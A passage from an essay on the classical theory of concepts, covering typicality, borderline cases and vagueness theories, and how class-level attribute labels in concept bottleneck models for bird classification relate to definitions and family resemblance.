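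Classical theorists have tried to explain why atypical members take longer to categorise. Laurence and Margolis describe a model, taken from *The Classical View*, in which atypical members have more features than typical ones and people check every feature in turn. But people usually list more features for typical members. The model also implies that people should take longer to judge that a chicken is not a fish than that a robin is not a fish, and they do not.

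### Core and identification procedure

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their results fit a theory in which a concept has two parts, a core and an identification procedure. The core defines membership. The identification procedure is how people recognise members in practice, and it may rely on features that are quick to check but neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent, while grey hair and glasses belong to the identification procedure. Typicality would then depend on how well something matches the identification procedure, so it could vary even when the core applies equally to every member.

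In a comment on the essay *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, a reader describes having drawn and recognised circles for years before learning that a circle is the set of points in a plane equally distant from a centre. Recognising circles by how they look does not make that definition less accurate.

*The Classical View* uses the same distinction to reinterpret the lists of attributes. The core of "clothing" might contain an abstract feature such as "intended to be worn by a human". People who list visible attributes would find little in common among a coat, a sock and a hat. The listed attributes might belong to the identification procedure, and the core could still be a definition. Such a definition is hard to complete, however, because spectacles and hearing aids are also intended to be worn by humans.

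The distinction protects the classical theory but removes part of its appeal, because if people sort things by a separate procedure, definitions no longer explain how they categorise them. A defender could also attribute every awkward result to the identification procedure, and then no experiment of this kind could count against a definitional core.

The distinction is more convincing when independent evidence of a core exists. Arithmetic provides this evidence for "odd number", and the participants said that membership was not a matter of degree. Nobody has produced a checkable core for "furniture". The psychologist Malt suggests that natural kinds, such as plants and animals, seem to have something much more like a core than artefacts do, although people often do not know necessary and sufficient features for natural kinds either.

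People need not know a concept's core. Laurence and Margolis use the example of smallpox, which people once attributed to evil spirits or bad blood. Those people were wrong about smallpox, so they must have been thinking of the same disease that we are. If their beliefs had defined their concept, it would have referred to something else. So a list of conditions in their minds did not determine which illnesses were smallpox.

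A classifier that receives only photographs has to work from visible signs, as an identification procedure does.

### Disagreement and changes of mind

Typicality ratings measure how good an example something is, which presupposes that it is an example. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership itself. In each of two separate sessions, 30 students looked at 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and decided whether the item belonged to the category. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

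The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that highly typical items such as a chair were furniture and that unrelated items such as a cucumber were not. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers in the second session. According to a textbook quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students reversed 22% of their decisions about intermediate items, compared with under 3% for the best examples and the clear non-members. The low rate for clear cases rules out general carelessness as an explanation.

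Disagreement between people is not much of a problem for the classical theory by itself, because two people might have different sharp definitions of furniture, one that includes bookends and one that excludes them. It is harder to explain why the same person would reverse their answer, since someone who applies a single sharp definition to the same facts should answer the same way each time.

The reversal rate also gives a rough idea of how unsure people were. If someone says "yes" to an item with probability p each time, independently of the previous answer, the chance of giving different answers on the two occasions is 2p(1 − p). Pure guessing, with p = 0.5, would produce reversals half the time. If all the intermediate items were alike, a rate of 22% would correspond to a p of about 0.87 or 0.13, meaning that the students leaned fairly strongly one way on each item. But the average probably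 combines some items on which they hardly wavered with others on which they came close to guessing.

Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with typicality along a threshold curve, as one would expect if people accepted an item when it was similar enough to a typical member. Some items departed systematically from the curve. Hampton used further data to trace some of these departures to the effects of unfamiliarity and irrelevant associations on the typicality ratings. Typicality is therefore related to membership but not identical to it.

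*The Classical View* offers two ways to reconcile unclear cases with definitions. Someone who is unsure whether a tomato is a fruit may have a concept of fruit that is missing one of its defining features. Or "fruit" may have two definitions, a technical one that tomatoes meet because they have seeds, and an everyday one that they don't meet because of their role in meals. A person who switches between the two could change their answer even though neither definition is vague.

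Both explanations work well for tomatoes, because botany provides a technical definition that many people know only in part. They work less well for bookends, because there is no science of furniture to complete a person's concept and no obvious pair of definitions to switch between. Malt draws a similar contrast and says that some artefacts seem hard to classify because the boundaries between categories are unclear, as when people wonder whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance.

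The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with the word "obese". We might be unsure whether a boy is obese until we divide his weight by the square of his height, and still be unsure if the result is close to the limit. Further tests could account for his muscle and bones. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the question. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results probably include both kinds of uncertainty, since a student may hesitate over a tomato because they don't know enough botany, but over bookends even when there is nothing left to learn about them. Only the second kind involves an absolute borderline case, which philosophers have studied under the name of vagueness.

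### The sorites

The sorites puzzle, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows how hard vagueness is to eliminate. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, trace it to Eubulides of Miletus, who argued about heaps of grain in the 4th century BCE. The puzzle applies equally well to an attribute such as "red".

Imagine a row of 1,001 colour patches that runs from a clear red to a clear yellow, in steps so small that nobody can tell neighbouring patches apart by eye. The argument has two premises:

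1. Patch 1 is red.
2. For every patch in the row, if it is red, so is the next one.

In a row of 1,001 patches that runs from red to yellow, each patch looks exactly like the next. The first premise is that patch 1 is red, and the second is that if any patch in the row is red, so is the next one. Applying the second premise 1,000 times leads to the conclusion that patch 1,001 is red, but that patch is yellow. The first premise is obviously true and the reasoning only repeats "if this, then that", so the second premise looks like the one to reject. Rejecting it seems to mean that somewhere in the row a red patch stands next to one that is not red, although the two look exactly alike.

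The puzzle would arise even if "red" had a definition. Someone could define "tall" as "well above average in height" and then make the same argument about "well above average", one millimetre at a time.

### Definitions made of vague words

This suggests a reply on behalf of the classical theory. Laurence and Margolis illustrate the reply with "black cat". Something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat. That definition is as good as one could want, yet a very dark grey cat may be a borderline case. As with "bachelor" and "adult", the definition is exactly as vague as the concept it defines.

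When a definition joins its features with "and", an item is usually borderline if at least one feature is borderline and none is clearly absent. If an animal is plainly a cat but it is unclear whether it is black, it is also unclear whether it is a black cat. An animal that might be either a domestic cat or a close relative is clearly not a black cat if its fur is pure white, because it clearly lacks one of the features.

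Borderline cases give a way to test a proposed definition. If a dark grey cat's colour is the only thing in doubt, deciding to count dark grey as black should also settle whether it is a black cat. If people are still unsure after settling every feature on the list, the definition has left something out. A definition can also be too sharp. "At least 180 centimetres" cannot be the ordinary meaning of "tall", because it has a definite boundary and "tall" does not.

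The reply is much less helpful for carpets. Furniture shops sell them, and people install them along with couches and chairs when furnishing a home, but it feels wrong either to call them furniture or to deny that they are. To explain this in the same way, a classical theorist would have to name the features that define "furniture" and show which of them is unclear for carpets. Laurence and Margolis admit that nobody has a workable definition. They suggest that the difficulty may come down to the general lack of definitions, which seems right, since the reply shows only that a concept can be vague and still have a definition.

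The reply also does not apply to the simplest concepts. "Black cat" is vague because "black" is vague, but "black" may have no definition that could explain its own vagueness in the same way. A classical theorist who, like Locke, leaves simple colour ideas undefined can accept this. Someone who requires every definition to settle every possible case cannot use the reply unless the apparent vagueness is really something else.

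### Three accounts of a borderline case

Suppose patch 500, an orange-red, is a borderline case of "red". Philosophers disagree about what that means and about which step of the sorites is wrong.

According to the epistemic account, "red" has a sharp boundary, but nobody knows where it is. Alxatib and Pelletier name Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson as its main modern advocates. On this account, patch 500 is either red or not, and the second premise of the sorites is false at exactly one point in the row. If the last red patch were number 483, nobody could discover this by looking, because patch 484 looks the same. This explains why people cannot find the boundary, but it is hard to see how their use of the word could have placed it at 483 rather than 482. The account suits a strict classical theorist, because a definition could then settle every case even though people could not.

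Supervaluationists hold that usage limits where a vague word's boundary can lie without fixing it exactly. They consider every admissible sharpening of the word, meaning every precise boundary that respects the clear cases. A sentence is true if it is true on all the sharpenings, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this with cut-offs for "tall" at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A person of 185 centimetres is tall on all three, and a person of 170 on none. A person of 179 centimetres is tall only on the first, so "this person is tall" is neither true nor false.

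On every sharpening of "red" there is a last red patch, so the second premise of the sorites is false. But the last patch is a different one on each sharpening. Supervaluationists must therefore accept that "there is a last red patch" is true, although "this is the last one" is not true of any patch. Many people find this odd, but supervaluationists think it explains why the puzzle is compelling.

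Degree theorists let truth vary continuously between 0 and 1. "Patch 1 is red" has degree 1, "patch 1,001 is red" has degree 0, and "patch 500 is red" might have about 0.5. If each step along the row lowers the degree by 0.001, then on one common rule "if this patch is red, so is the next" has degree 0.999. Each step of the sorites looks compelling because it is almost completely true, but 1,000 losses of 0.001 add up to 1. The account fits the impression that the colour fades gradually, but it gives every patch an exact number. Asking why a patch should have degree 0.5 and not 0.49 is much like asking why the sharp boundary should be at patch 483.

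The definition of "black cat" holds on all three accounts. If "black" has a hidden boundary, "black cat" has one in the corresponding place. If "black" has many sharpenings, then on each of them the black cats are exactly the things that are both black and cats. On the degree account, the definition holds if the degree to which something is a black cat always equals the degree to which it is black and a cat. The choice of account determines whether a definition can be expected to give an answer in every case, but not whether concepts have definitions.

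McCloskey and Glucksberg took their results to suggest that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. Their data fit that view, but people would also disagree and change their minds if there were a sharp boundary that they could not locate, or several acceptable places to draw one.

### "Red and not red"

The accounts differ clearly over the sentence "patch 500 is red and not red". The usual version of the degree theory calculates the value of "not" by subtracting from 1, and gives "A and B" the smaller of the two values. This is the minimum rule. If "patch 500 is red" has degree 0.5, then "patch 500 is not red" has degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the whole sentence has degree

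min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5.

A contradiction therefore counts as half true. For a clearer red, with degree 0.9, the same calculation gives min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The contradiction's value is highest in the middle of the row and falls to 0 at both ends.

Now suppose 0.5 is instead a probability, such as the confidence of someone who believes there is a fact about whether patch 500 is red but does not know it. The probability that the patch is not red is also 0.5, but the probability that it is both red and not red is 0, because the two possibilities exclude each other. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 to get 0.25 would be a mistake, because this gives the joint probability only for independent events, and a statement and its negation are not independent here.

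| Treatment of patch 500 | "It is red" | "It is red and not red" | "It is red or not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown sharp boundary | true or false, but unknowable | false | true |
| truth on every admissible sharpening | neither true nor false | false | true |
| degrees, with the minimum rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| probability | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column uses the companion rule for degrees, which gives "A or B" the larger of the two values. The two 0.5s in the "It is red" column mean different things, but the difference shows only in the values for the compound sentences.

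The minimum rule gives "Patch 500 is red and red" a value of min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, the same as the contradiction "Patch 500 is red and not red". The values match because the rule uses only the two numbers, not whether one statement denies the other. A critic will say that the contradiction should be completely false, however unclear the colour is. A degree theorist can answer that "it is and it isn't" is just what people say about such colours.

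### Do people accept such sentences?

In experiments, Alxatib and Pelletier found that people readily judge "he is tall and not tall" to be true of a man of medium height. They also readily accept "he is neither tall nor not tall". Both sentences are contradictions in classical logic, the second because not being "not tall" means being tall.

This counts against the simple prediction that people will treat such sentences as false whatever the man's height. Supervaluationists have difficulty explaining this because no sharpening makes a man both tall and not tall. Alxatib and Pelletier discuss a related view, subvaluationism, on which a sentence is true if at least one sharpening makes it true. On this view, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" are both true of a man of 179 centimetres, but "he is tall and not tall" is still not true, because the two halves are true on different sharpenings.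 Alxatib and Pelletier propose an account that unifies the two views and adds a pragmatic element, about how people use sentences in conversation.

The minimum rule does better, since it gives the contradiction its highest value for a man of middling height, but that value is only 0.5. To explain why people call the sentence true, a degree theorist would have to add that people accept sentences that are only half true. People should then be equally willing to accept "he is tall" and "he is not tall", since each also has degree 0.5.

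People who say that a man is tall and not tall may not be contradicting themselves. The philosopher Égré models judgements of height as noisy and supposes that people compare them with a criterion that can shift. They may mean that the man is tall by a relaxed standard but not by a demanding one. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, argue that a model based on ordinary probability does not adequately cover the experimental results and needs substantial changes. Explanations of the same answers therefore disagree about what people mean.

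The answers offered in an experiment can also favour one theory. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that if researchers offer "true", "false", "other-valued" and "can't tell", people may read the options as "completely true", "completely false" and "somewhere in between". They might then reserve "true" for giants and put quite tall people in the middle. Others might read the options as degrees of certainty. After an earlier experiment with Italian speakers, in 1999, Bonini and colleagues favoured the view that vagueness is ignorance. Alxatib and Pelletier argue that the results partly support gaps between truth and falsity instead.

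Even a reliable explanation of these answers would not show whether "tall" has a definition. If "tall" means "well above average in height", a man of middling height could just as easily be both well above average and not well above average.

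## Do the standard bird labels give every species a definition?

Most bird classifiers of this kind learn from labels with no borderline cases, because every entry is 0 or 1. The labels also do not vary within a species, because Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same 112 values. A rule of the form "x is an American crow if and only if x has exactly these values" can therefore be true of the whole dataset. However, its truth depends on how the researchers prepared the labels, and the labels people originally gave individual photographs do not support it.

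### From 312 attributes to 112

In the original dataset, a single crowdworker looked at each photograph and marked which of the 312 attributes the bird had. The workers were not birding experts, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention that for some species, certain workers might report a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. To reduce this noise, they processed the labels in three steps:

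1. For each species and attribute, they checked whether workers had marked the attribute as present in more than half of the photographs. If so, the species got a 1, and otherwise a 0.
2. They gave that value to every photograph of the species, whatever its own worker had marked.
3. They dropped every attribute that had a 1 in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

The workers' marks are instance-level labels, each describing one photograph. Voting combines them into class-level labels, which describe a species and are the same for all its photographs.

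Suppose that 60 photographs of an invented species show 35 males with red breasts and 25 females with brown ones, and that the workers mark them all correctly. "Red breast" is marked in 58% of the photographs and "brown breast" in 42%, so under the majority rule all 60 get a 1 for red and a 0 for brown. Each female now has two wrong labels. If the photographs had happened to show 29 males and 31 females, the males would have the wrong labels instead. With 30 of each, neither colour would have a majority, and the labels would give the species neither a red nor a brown breast.

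Voting on each attribute separately can even produce a combination that no bird has. Here is another invented species, with three forms and 20 photographs of each:

| Form | Crested head | White throat | Striped wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult male | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| adult female | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| young bird | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| label after voting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each attribute wins the vote by 40 photographs to 20, so the species is labeled with all three, although no photograph shows a bird with all three. The forms are related only by family resemblance, but after voting every member appears to have the same three attributes. Class-level labels therefore cannot be evidence that the members of a species have attributes in common, because the vote gives all members the same labels whether or not they share the attributes.

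*MonoQPM* (2026) compares species by the fraction of photographs in which workers saw each of the 312 attributes, without rounding it to 0 or 1. The species with red-breasted males would then keep 0.58 for "red breast" and 0.42 for "brown breast".

### Definitions within the dataset

Let v(s) be the list of 112 values that species s has after voting. Every photograph of s has this list, because the researchers copied it there, so having v(s) is necessary for being a photograph of s in the dataset. If no other species has the same list, having v(s) is also sufficient. Within the dataset, then,

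x is an s if and only if x has the values v(s).

This fits the classical schema, with 112 features joined by "and". Many of the features are absences, such as not having white eyes. The classical theory allows absences, since "unmarried" is part of the definition of a bachelor. Some definitions also need them. If one species has only black wings and a black bill, and another has these plus white eyes, then black wings and a black bill are not sufficient for the first species, because the second has them too.

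Saralajew and colleagues state that each species has a unique list, but the appendix they refer to does not compare the lists. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) provides indirect evidence, because replacing all the predicted attributes with the class-level labels reduced the error in predicting the species to 0%. If two species had the same list, the final layer would give the same answer for both and misclassify every photograph of at least one of them. With 5,794 test photographs of 200 species, one such pair would leave an error of about 0.5%. No two species share a list, then, unless Shin and colleagues rounded their figure down. The same replacement on SkinCon, a set of images of skin disease, left an error of about 29%, so correct attributes do not always determine the category.

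Eight yes-or-no attributes are enough to give 200 species different lists, because 2⁸ = 256, and the dataset has 112 attributes. Even lists filled in by tossing a coin would almost certainly all be different. So, as with the exact list of games, we learn very little about birds from the fact that the real lists separate the species.

Some researchers still value the labels for this property. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) says that one reason for voting is to make the attributes "truly complete", so that they can fully describe each species label. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) also treats the attributes as a complete set. Researchers who want an incomplete set keep a random quarter of the attribute groups, which leaves 22 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues, however, describe the ordinary dataset as incomplete. The two descriptions are compatible because the 112 attributes determine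 the species with the class-level labels but fall well short of doing so with the workers' own labels.

Koh and colleagues call the shared labels an approximation that is mostly true, and they name hidden body parts and differences of sex and age as exceptions. Using these labels does not mean that the researchers believe a crow must have black wings.

### What the workers marked

Saralajew and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for every photograph and attribute, and found that the labels agreed in about 82% of cases. This means that, on average, about 20 of a photograph's 112 class-level labels differ from what its worker marked. The workers also rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 ("definitely"). Agreement rose only to about 84% when the researchers kept just the labels rated 4, which were about 55% of the total.

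Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and does not come from labels that workers were unsure about. But workers can also be wrong about labels they are sure of. For example, someone who has never heard the word "rufous" may be sure that a rufous belly is red.

Some of the 82% agreement is also to be expected, because a majority vote always matches at least half of the marks that went into it, and labels that are mostly 0 will often agree by chance. Koh and colleagues report that, on average, about one attribute is present for every nine that are absent.

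The audit identifies three causes of disagreement. The photograph may hide a body part that the species label describes. The bird may belong to a minority of its species, like the females in the invented example. Or the worker may have made a mistake, such as marking attributes of the tail when only the head is visible. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute that the class-level label treats as absent. A hidden part would normally lead the worker to omit an attribute that the label treats as present, so most of the mismatch probably comes from minority birds and workers' mistakes.

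Hidden parts still cause practical problems. For a study with human participants, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) chose six attributes that help to distinguish two sparrow species. The researchers had to discard every photograph in which a relevant body part was not clearly visible, because participants could not have checked the model's answers. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that learning that hooves were important for recognising a cow does not help if the picture shows no hooves.

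### Looking up the attributes

Class-level labels also let a model get the attributes right without looking for them. Someone who recognises an American crow by its outline can recite all 112 of its attribute values without checking the bill or the eyes. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to a lookup table, with the species as the key and the attributes as the entry. A model that always identified the species correctly could predict every attribute correctly this way. It would infer the features from the category, whereas in the classical theory, people check the features to find the category.

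Koh and colleagues' models predicted the attributes with about 97% accuracy, which is a reason to suspect that they use cues to the species but does not prove it. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model which reported only what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that it could do much better only by using such cues. But such a model could score well above 82% without them, depending on how many of the disagreements between workers and class-level labels are workers' mistakes. If a worker wrongly marks a crow's wing as brown, for example, a model that identifies the wing's color correctly will match the class-level label.

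### Why only 37.5%?

To test how well the attributes identify the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' own labels for each photograph, without the photograph. They used logistic regression, a small neural network and a method that combines many decision trees. The neural network did best, getting 37.5% of the test photographs right, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers left the class-level labels out of this test because a classifier could memorise each species' list.

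They also trained joint bottleneck models, which learn attributes and species together, on photographs with each kind of label:

| Labels used in training | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| class-level | 94.8% | 72.6% |
| instance-level | 80.2% | 58.2% |

Even with instance-level labels, the joint model identified far more birds than the best classifier that received the workers' labels directly. Its attribute scores must therefore contain information about the species that those labels lack, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes only part of it. Some of this information may be leakage, and some may be legitimate visual detail that a yes-or-no label cannot record, such as the exact shade of a wing.

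A definition should identify every member of a species, so the 37.5% figure could be low because bird species have no defining attributes, but it could also be low for other reasons.

Suppose that every species did have a perfect list, and that each label on a photograph had a probability of 0.18 of being wrong, independently of the others. A classifier that picks the species with the nearest list would confuse two species that differ in three attributes if at least two of those three labels were wrong. The probability of this is

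3 × 0.18² × 0.82 + 0.18³ ≈ 0.085.

The probability of confusing two species that differ in 20 attributes is below 1 in 1,000, so independent mistakes would reduce accuracy to 37.5% only if most species had several close lookalikes. But real mistakes tend to occur together, and such mistakes reduce accuracy more than independent ones. A hidden tail can affect all the tail attributes at once, and a worker who chooses "red" when the right answer is "rufous" gets two labels wrong.

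Saralajew and colleagues also tried hiding the labels that workers were unsure about. This did not improve the best result, and hiding all but the most certain labels made it clearly worse. Noise could still be an explanation, because hiding a label removes information as well as a possible mistake.

The limited list of attributes may be another reason. An attribute found in only one species would be the best candidate for defining it, but Koh and colleagues' third step removes such attributes. Every remaining attribute belongs to at least ten species, so none can identify a species by itself. The list also leaves out anything a photograph cannot show, such as song or ancestry.

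The small number of training photographs, only about 24 per species, may also have limited accuracy. Because all three kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy, the researchers infer that the labels limited it rather than the classifiers. But having so few photographs would have limited all three kinds too.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling. In a better test, several experienced birders would label each photograph independently, using a longer list of attributes. If accuracy then rose close to 100%, noise or the short list would explain the 37%. If it stayed low, that would be much stronger evidence that visible attributes do not define the species. The existing result does show that the neat definitions in the class-level labels do not hold for the labels of individual photographs.

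### Recognising a wing by the head

As part of the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also examined which part of a photograph a model uses to predict each attribute. They built a model that computes each attribute score from a single patch, 33 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image, so they could trace every score to a particular place. The dataset records where the bird's body parts are. For attributes that the model correctly predicted as present, they counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right part. They did this for one version trained on class-level labels and another trained on instance-level labels.

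| Body part the attribute describes | Right place, class-level labels | Right place, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |

The version trained on class-level labels mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. This works well when all photographs of a species have the same labels, because a bird's head is a good guide to its species. The head therefore predicts "striped wing" about as well as the wing does, and it still works if the wing is hidden. With instance-level labels this works less well, because the wing label can differ between photographs in which the head looks the same.

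Better labels solved only part of the problem. Both versions did badly on tails and legs, which are small and hard to locate. In a stricter test, the researchers compared pairs of similar attributes on different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checked whether the patch was nearer to the right part. The version with class-level labels passed 52% of the time, and the other version passed 57% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

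Blurring parts of the photographs gave a similar result. In the version with class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's attributes by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model, a variant that passes several numbers per attribute to the final layer, blurring a part lowered the scores for its attributes by just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

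Standard bottleneck models, unlike the patch-based model, base each score on the whole image. The researchers therefore could not trace those models' scores in the same way, but the models have at least as much opportunity to use the bird's head.

Suppose the final layer applied a correct definition of the American crow that included "black wing", but the score for "black wing" depended on the bird's head. The model would not be checking whether the bird meets the definition. A person who looked at the wing and corrected the score would also be correcting something other than what the model measured.

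### Noise and minorities

Koh and colleagues had good reason to use majority voting, since each of their labels came from a single worker without expert knowledge. Suppose all members of a species have black wings and each worker independently has an 80% chance of marking them correctly. The majority is right about 94% of the time with five photographs, and is almost certain to be right with 60.

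The calculation assumes that the members are alike. If 35 of 60 workers mark a red breast, the other 25 may have made a mistake or been looking at females. The vote treats both cases the same way. It also doesn't correct mistakes that most workers make, such as calling a rufous belly red.

Shin and colleagues confirm that voting greatly reduces errors in predicting species. In experiments with artificial data, they found that the more the members of a category differed in their attributes, the more mistakes a model made, even after interventions. Voting avoids this problem by giving all members of a species the same attribute labels.

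They object that it does so at the expense of minorities. Most photographs of the black tern, a small waterbird, show black underparts, but some show white ones. After voting, the model learns to predict black underparts for the white birds too, and this helps it name the species correctly. If it predicts white, as anyone looking at the photograph would, it may name the wrong species. An intervention helps these birds only if it replaces the true colour with the majority's. The simulated interventions on this dataset do that because they take their corrections from the class-level labels. A real user would not have those labels and would enter what they saw. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are optimistic, partly because they assume that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

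Shin and colleagues give a similar example with people. Suppose a model predicts occupations from photographs, has race among its attributes, and learns from data in which most physicians are white. Voting would label every physician as white, so the model might recognise an Asian physician only by first predicting that he is white. Shin and colleagues concede that the example may be somewhat exaggerated, but the mechanism is real, as the tern example shows.

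Like the albino crow, a black tern with white underparts shows that the usual colour is not a necessary feature. Voting records the bird as black underneath, so the counterexample does not appear in the labels.

Hidden parts raise a similar problem during interventions. Koh and colleagues set an attribute to 0 if the relevant part is not visible, which treats a hidden attribute as an absent one. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so interventions should have made no difference. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with its wings out of view still has black wings, but the intervention sets that attribute to 0, which lowers the final layer's score for the right species.

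### Labels for individual x-rays

A concept bottleneck model does not need class-level labels. The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used have instance-level labels, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings. One might have large bone spurs, for example, while the other has a narrower joint space. A grade does not require one particular list of findings, so a model cannot predict all the findings correctly by working out the grade and looking up a list.

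These labels have weaknesses too. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and a third helped settle certain disagreements, but only one reader assessed most of the individual findings. The project that collected the x-rays also looked for most of these findings only in people who had a grade of at least 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, in one knee at some point. Researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. As a result, the findings could not distinguish most x-rays with grade 0 from those with grade 1, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. Many knees at the healthy end of the scale therefore share the same values because of their owners' grades, much as birds share the values of their species.

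## Can the model's final layer represent a category without defining attributes?

Class-level labels give each bird species a single list of 112 values, but the final layer does not have to use that list as a definition. It calculates a score for each category, and an attribute can raise the score without being required. In a linear final layer, the score of category c is

s = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

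where a₁ to aₖ are the attribute scores and w₁ to wₖ are the category's weights for them. The bias b is a fixed number that the category receives whatever the attributes are. The model normally outputs the category with the highest score.

A simple case has one category, hard scores and a threshold. An item is a member if the weighted sum of its scores is above the threshold. A threshold of 2.5 is equivalent to a bias of −2.5 with a threshold of 0.

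### From "all of these" to "most of these"

A linear score can encode a classical definition. If "black wing", "black bill" and "black eye" each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5, a bird with all three attributes scores 3 and is a member, while a bird that lacks any of them scores at most 2 and is not. Each attribute is therefore necessary, and the three are jointly sufficient. A negative weight can make the absence of an attribute necessary. With weights of 1 for "black wing", 1 for "black bill" and −1 for "white eye", and a threshold of 1.5, only birds with black wings, a black bill and no white eyes are members.

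Adding a fourth attribute with a weight of 1 and leaving the threshold at 2.5 changes the rule to "at least three of the four attributes". An item with three attributes scores 3 and passes, while an item with two scores 2 and fails. No attribute is necessary, because a member can lack any one of them.

Any two members of this category still share at least two attributes, so they have more in common than some of Wittgenstein's games do. If the threshold is lowered to 1.5, any two of the four attributes are enough for membership. One member may then have only the first two attributes and another only the last two, so they share none, like patience and the singing and dancing game.

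Having at least three of the four attributes is necessary and sufficient for membership in the first category, so a classical theorist could reply that all its members share this feature. But the feature is neither one of the listed attributes nor a conjunction of them. Wittgenstein would probably compare the reply to saying that the overlapping of the fibres runs through the whole thread.

The same weights can even work as a definition or as a measure of similarity, depending on how the model uses the score. Take a species' list of 112 values. Give each attribute a weight of 1 if the list marks it as present and −1 if the list marks it as absent, and set the bias to minus the number of attributes marked as present. A bird that matches the list perfectly then scores 0, and every mismatch lowers the score by 1:

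s = −(number of mismatches).

With a threshold of −0.5, the model accepts only a perfect match on all 112 features, as the full definition requires. If the model instead picks the species with the highest score, it picks the one whose list has the fewest mismatches. It then still classifies a crow with three wrong attribute values as a crow if every other species has at least four mismatches.

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) gives a weighted sum of differences as a simple measure of how unlike two things are. Otsuka associates such measures with family resemblance and with prototype theory, on which people classify an item by comparing it with a typical or average member of each category. A linear final layer that picks the highest score can therefore classify items in this way. Trained weights will usually be less regular than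 those of an exact prototype comparison, but the design doesn't force them to encode definitions.

### "Both or neither"

Some categories are beyond a single weighted sum. Suppose that the males of an invented species have a black cap and a red breast, and the females have neither. Every member of a second species has exactly one of the two attributes. To assign all these birds correctly, the first species would need a score above 0 in the first two cases below and not above 0 in the other two:

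| Bird | Score | Required |
|---|---|---|
| neither attribute | b | above 0 |
| both attributes | b + w₁ + w₂ | above 0 |
| black cap only | b + w₁ | 0 or below |
| red breast only | b + w₂ | 0 or below |

Adding the first two scores gives 2b + w₁ + w₂, which must be above 0. Adding the last two gives the same sum, which must be 0 or below. No choice of b, w₁ and w₂ satisfies both requirements. The final layer fails because a black cap changes the score by w₁ whether or not the bird has a red breast, whereas in this example the cap should count for the species only if the breast is red.

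Comparing the scores of the two species does not help, because the difference between two linear scores is itself a linear score, to which the same proof applies. But the proof does assume that the birds with exactly one attribute all belong to the same rival. If those with only a cap belong to one species and those with only a red breast to another, a linear layer can separate all three:

| Bird | Both-or-neither species: 0.5 | Cap-only species: a₁ − a₂ | Breast-only species: a₂ − a₁ |
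|---|---|---|---|
| neither attribute | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| both attributes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| black cap only | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| red breast only | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The first species has a constant score, and the model picks it when a bird has both attributes or neither, because the other two species score low on those birds. The categories a linear layer can represent therefore depend partly on how the dataset divides the other birds into species.

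A hidden layer, a set of intermediate units between the attributes and the categories, removes the limitation. In the original problem, one hidden unit h is enough. It equals 1 if the bird has both attributes and 0 otherwise. The score 0.5 − a₁ − a₂ + 2h is then 0.5 for birds with both attributes or neither, and −0.5 for birds with only one. With one hidden unit for every combination of attributes, a network could assign each combination to any category.

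On the standard bird labels, this extra flexibility makes little difference. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared several final layers on CUB, using the usual 112 attributes and hard scores. The linear layer identified 68.6% of the birds and a small neural network 70.4%. The small gap is not surprising, because the nearest-list weights already separate the class-level labels perfectly, and those labels cannot include a species with two forms, like the invented one.

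### What people find easy to learn

Psychologists call two categories linearly separable if a weighted sum of features can separate them perfectly. If people classified things by adding up evidence from separate features, they should learn such categories more easily than others, and might never learn a category whose members have either both of two features or neither. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) reports four experiments that found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on human classification.

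*Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) objected that most earlier experiments had used categories that had few items and were not very distinct. Its own experiments used larger, more distinct categories, and the results suggested that a linear constraint may matter more in those conditions.

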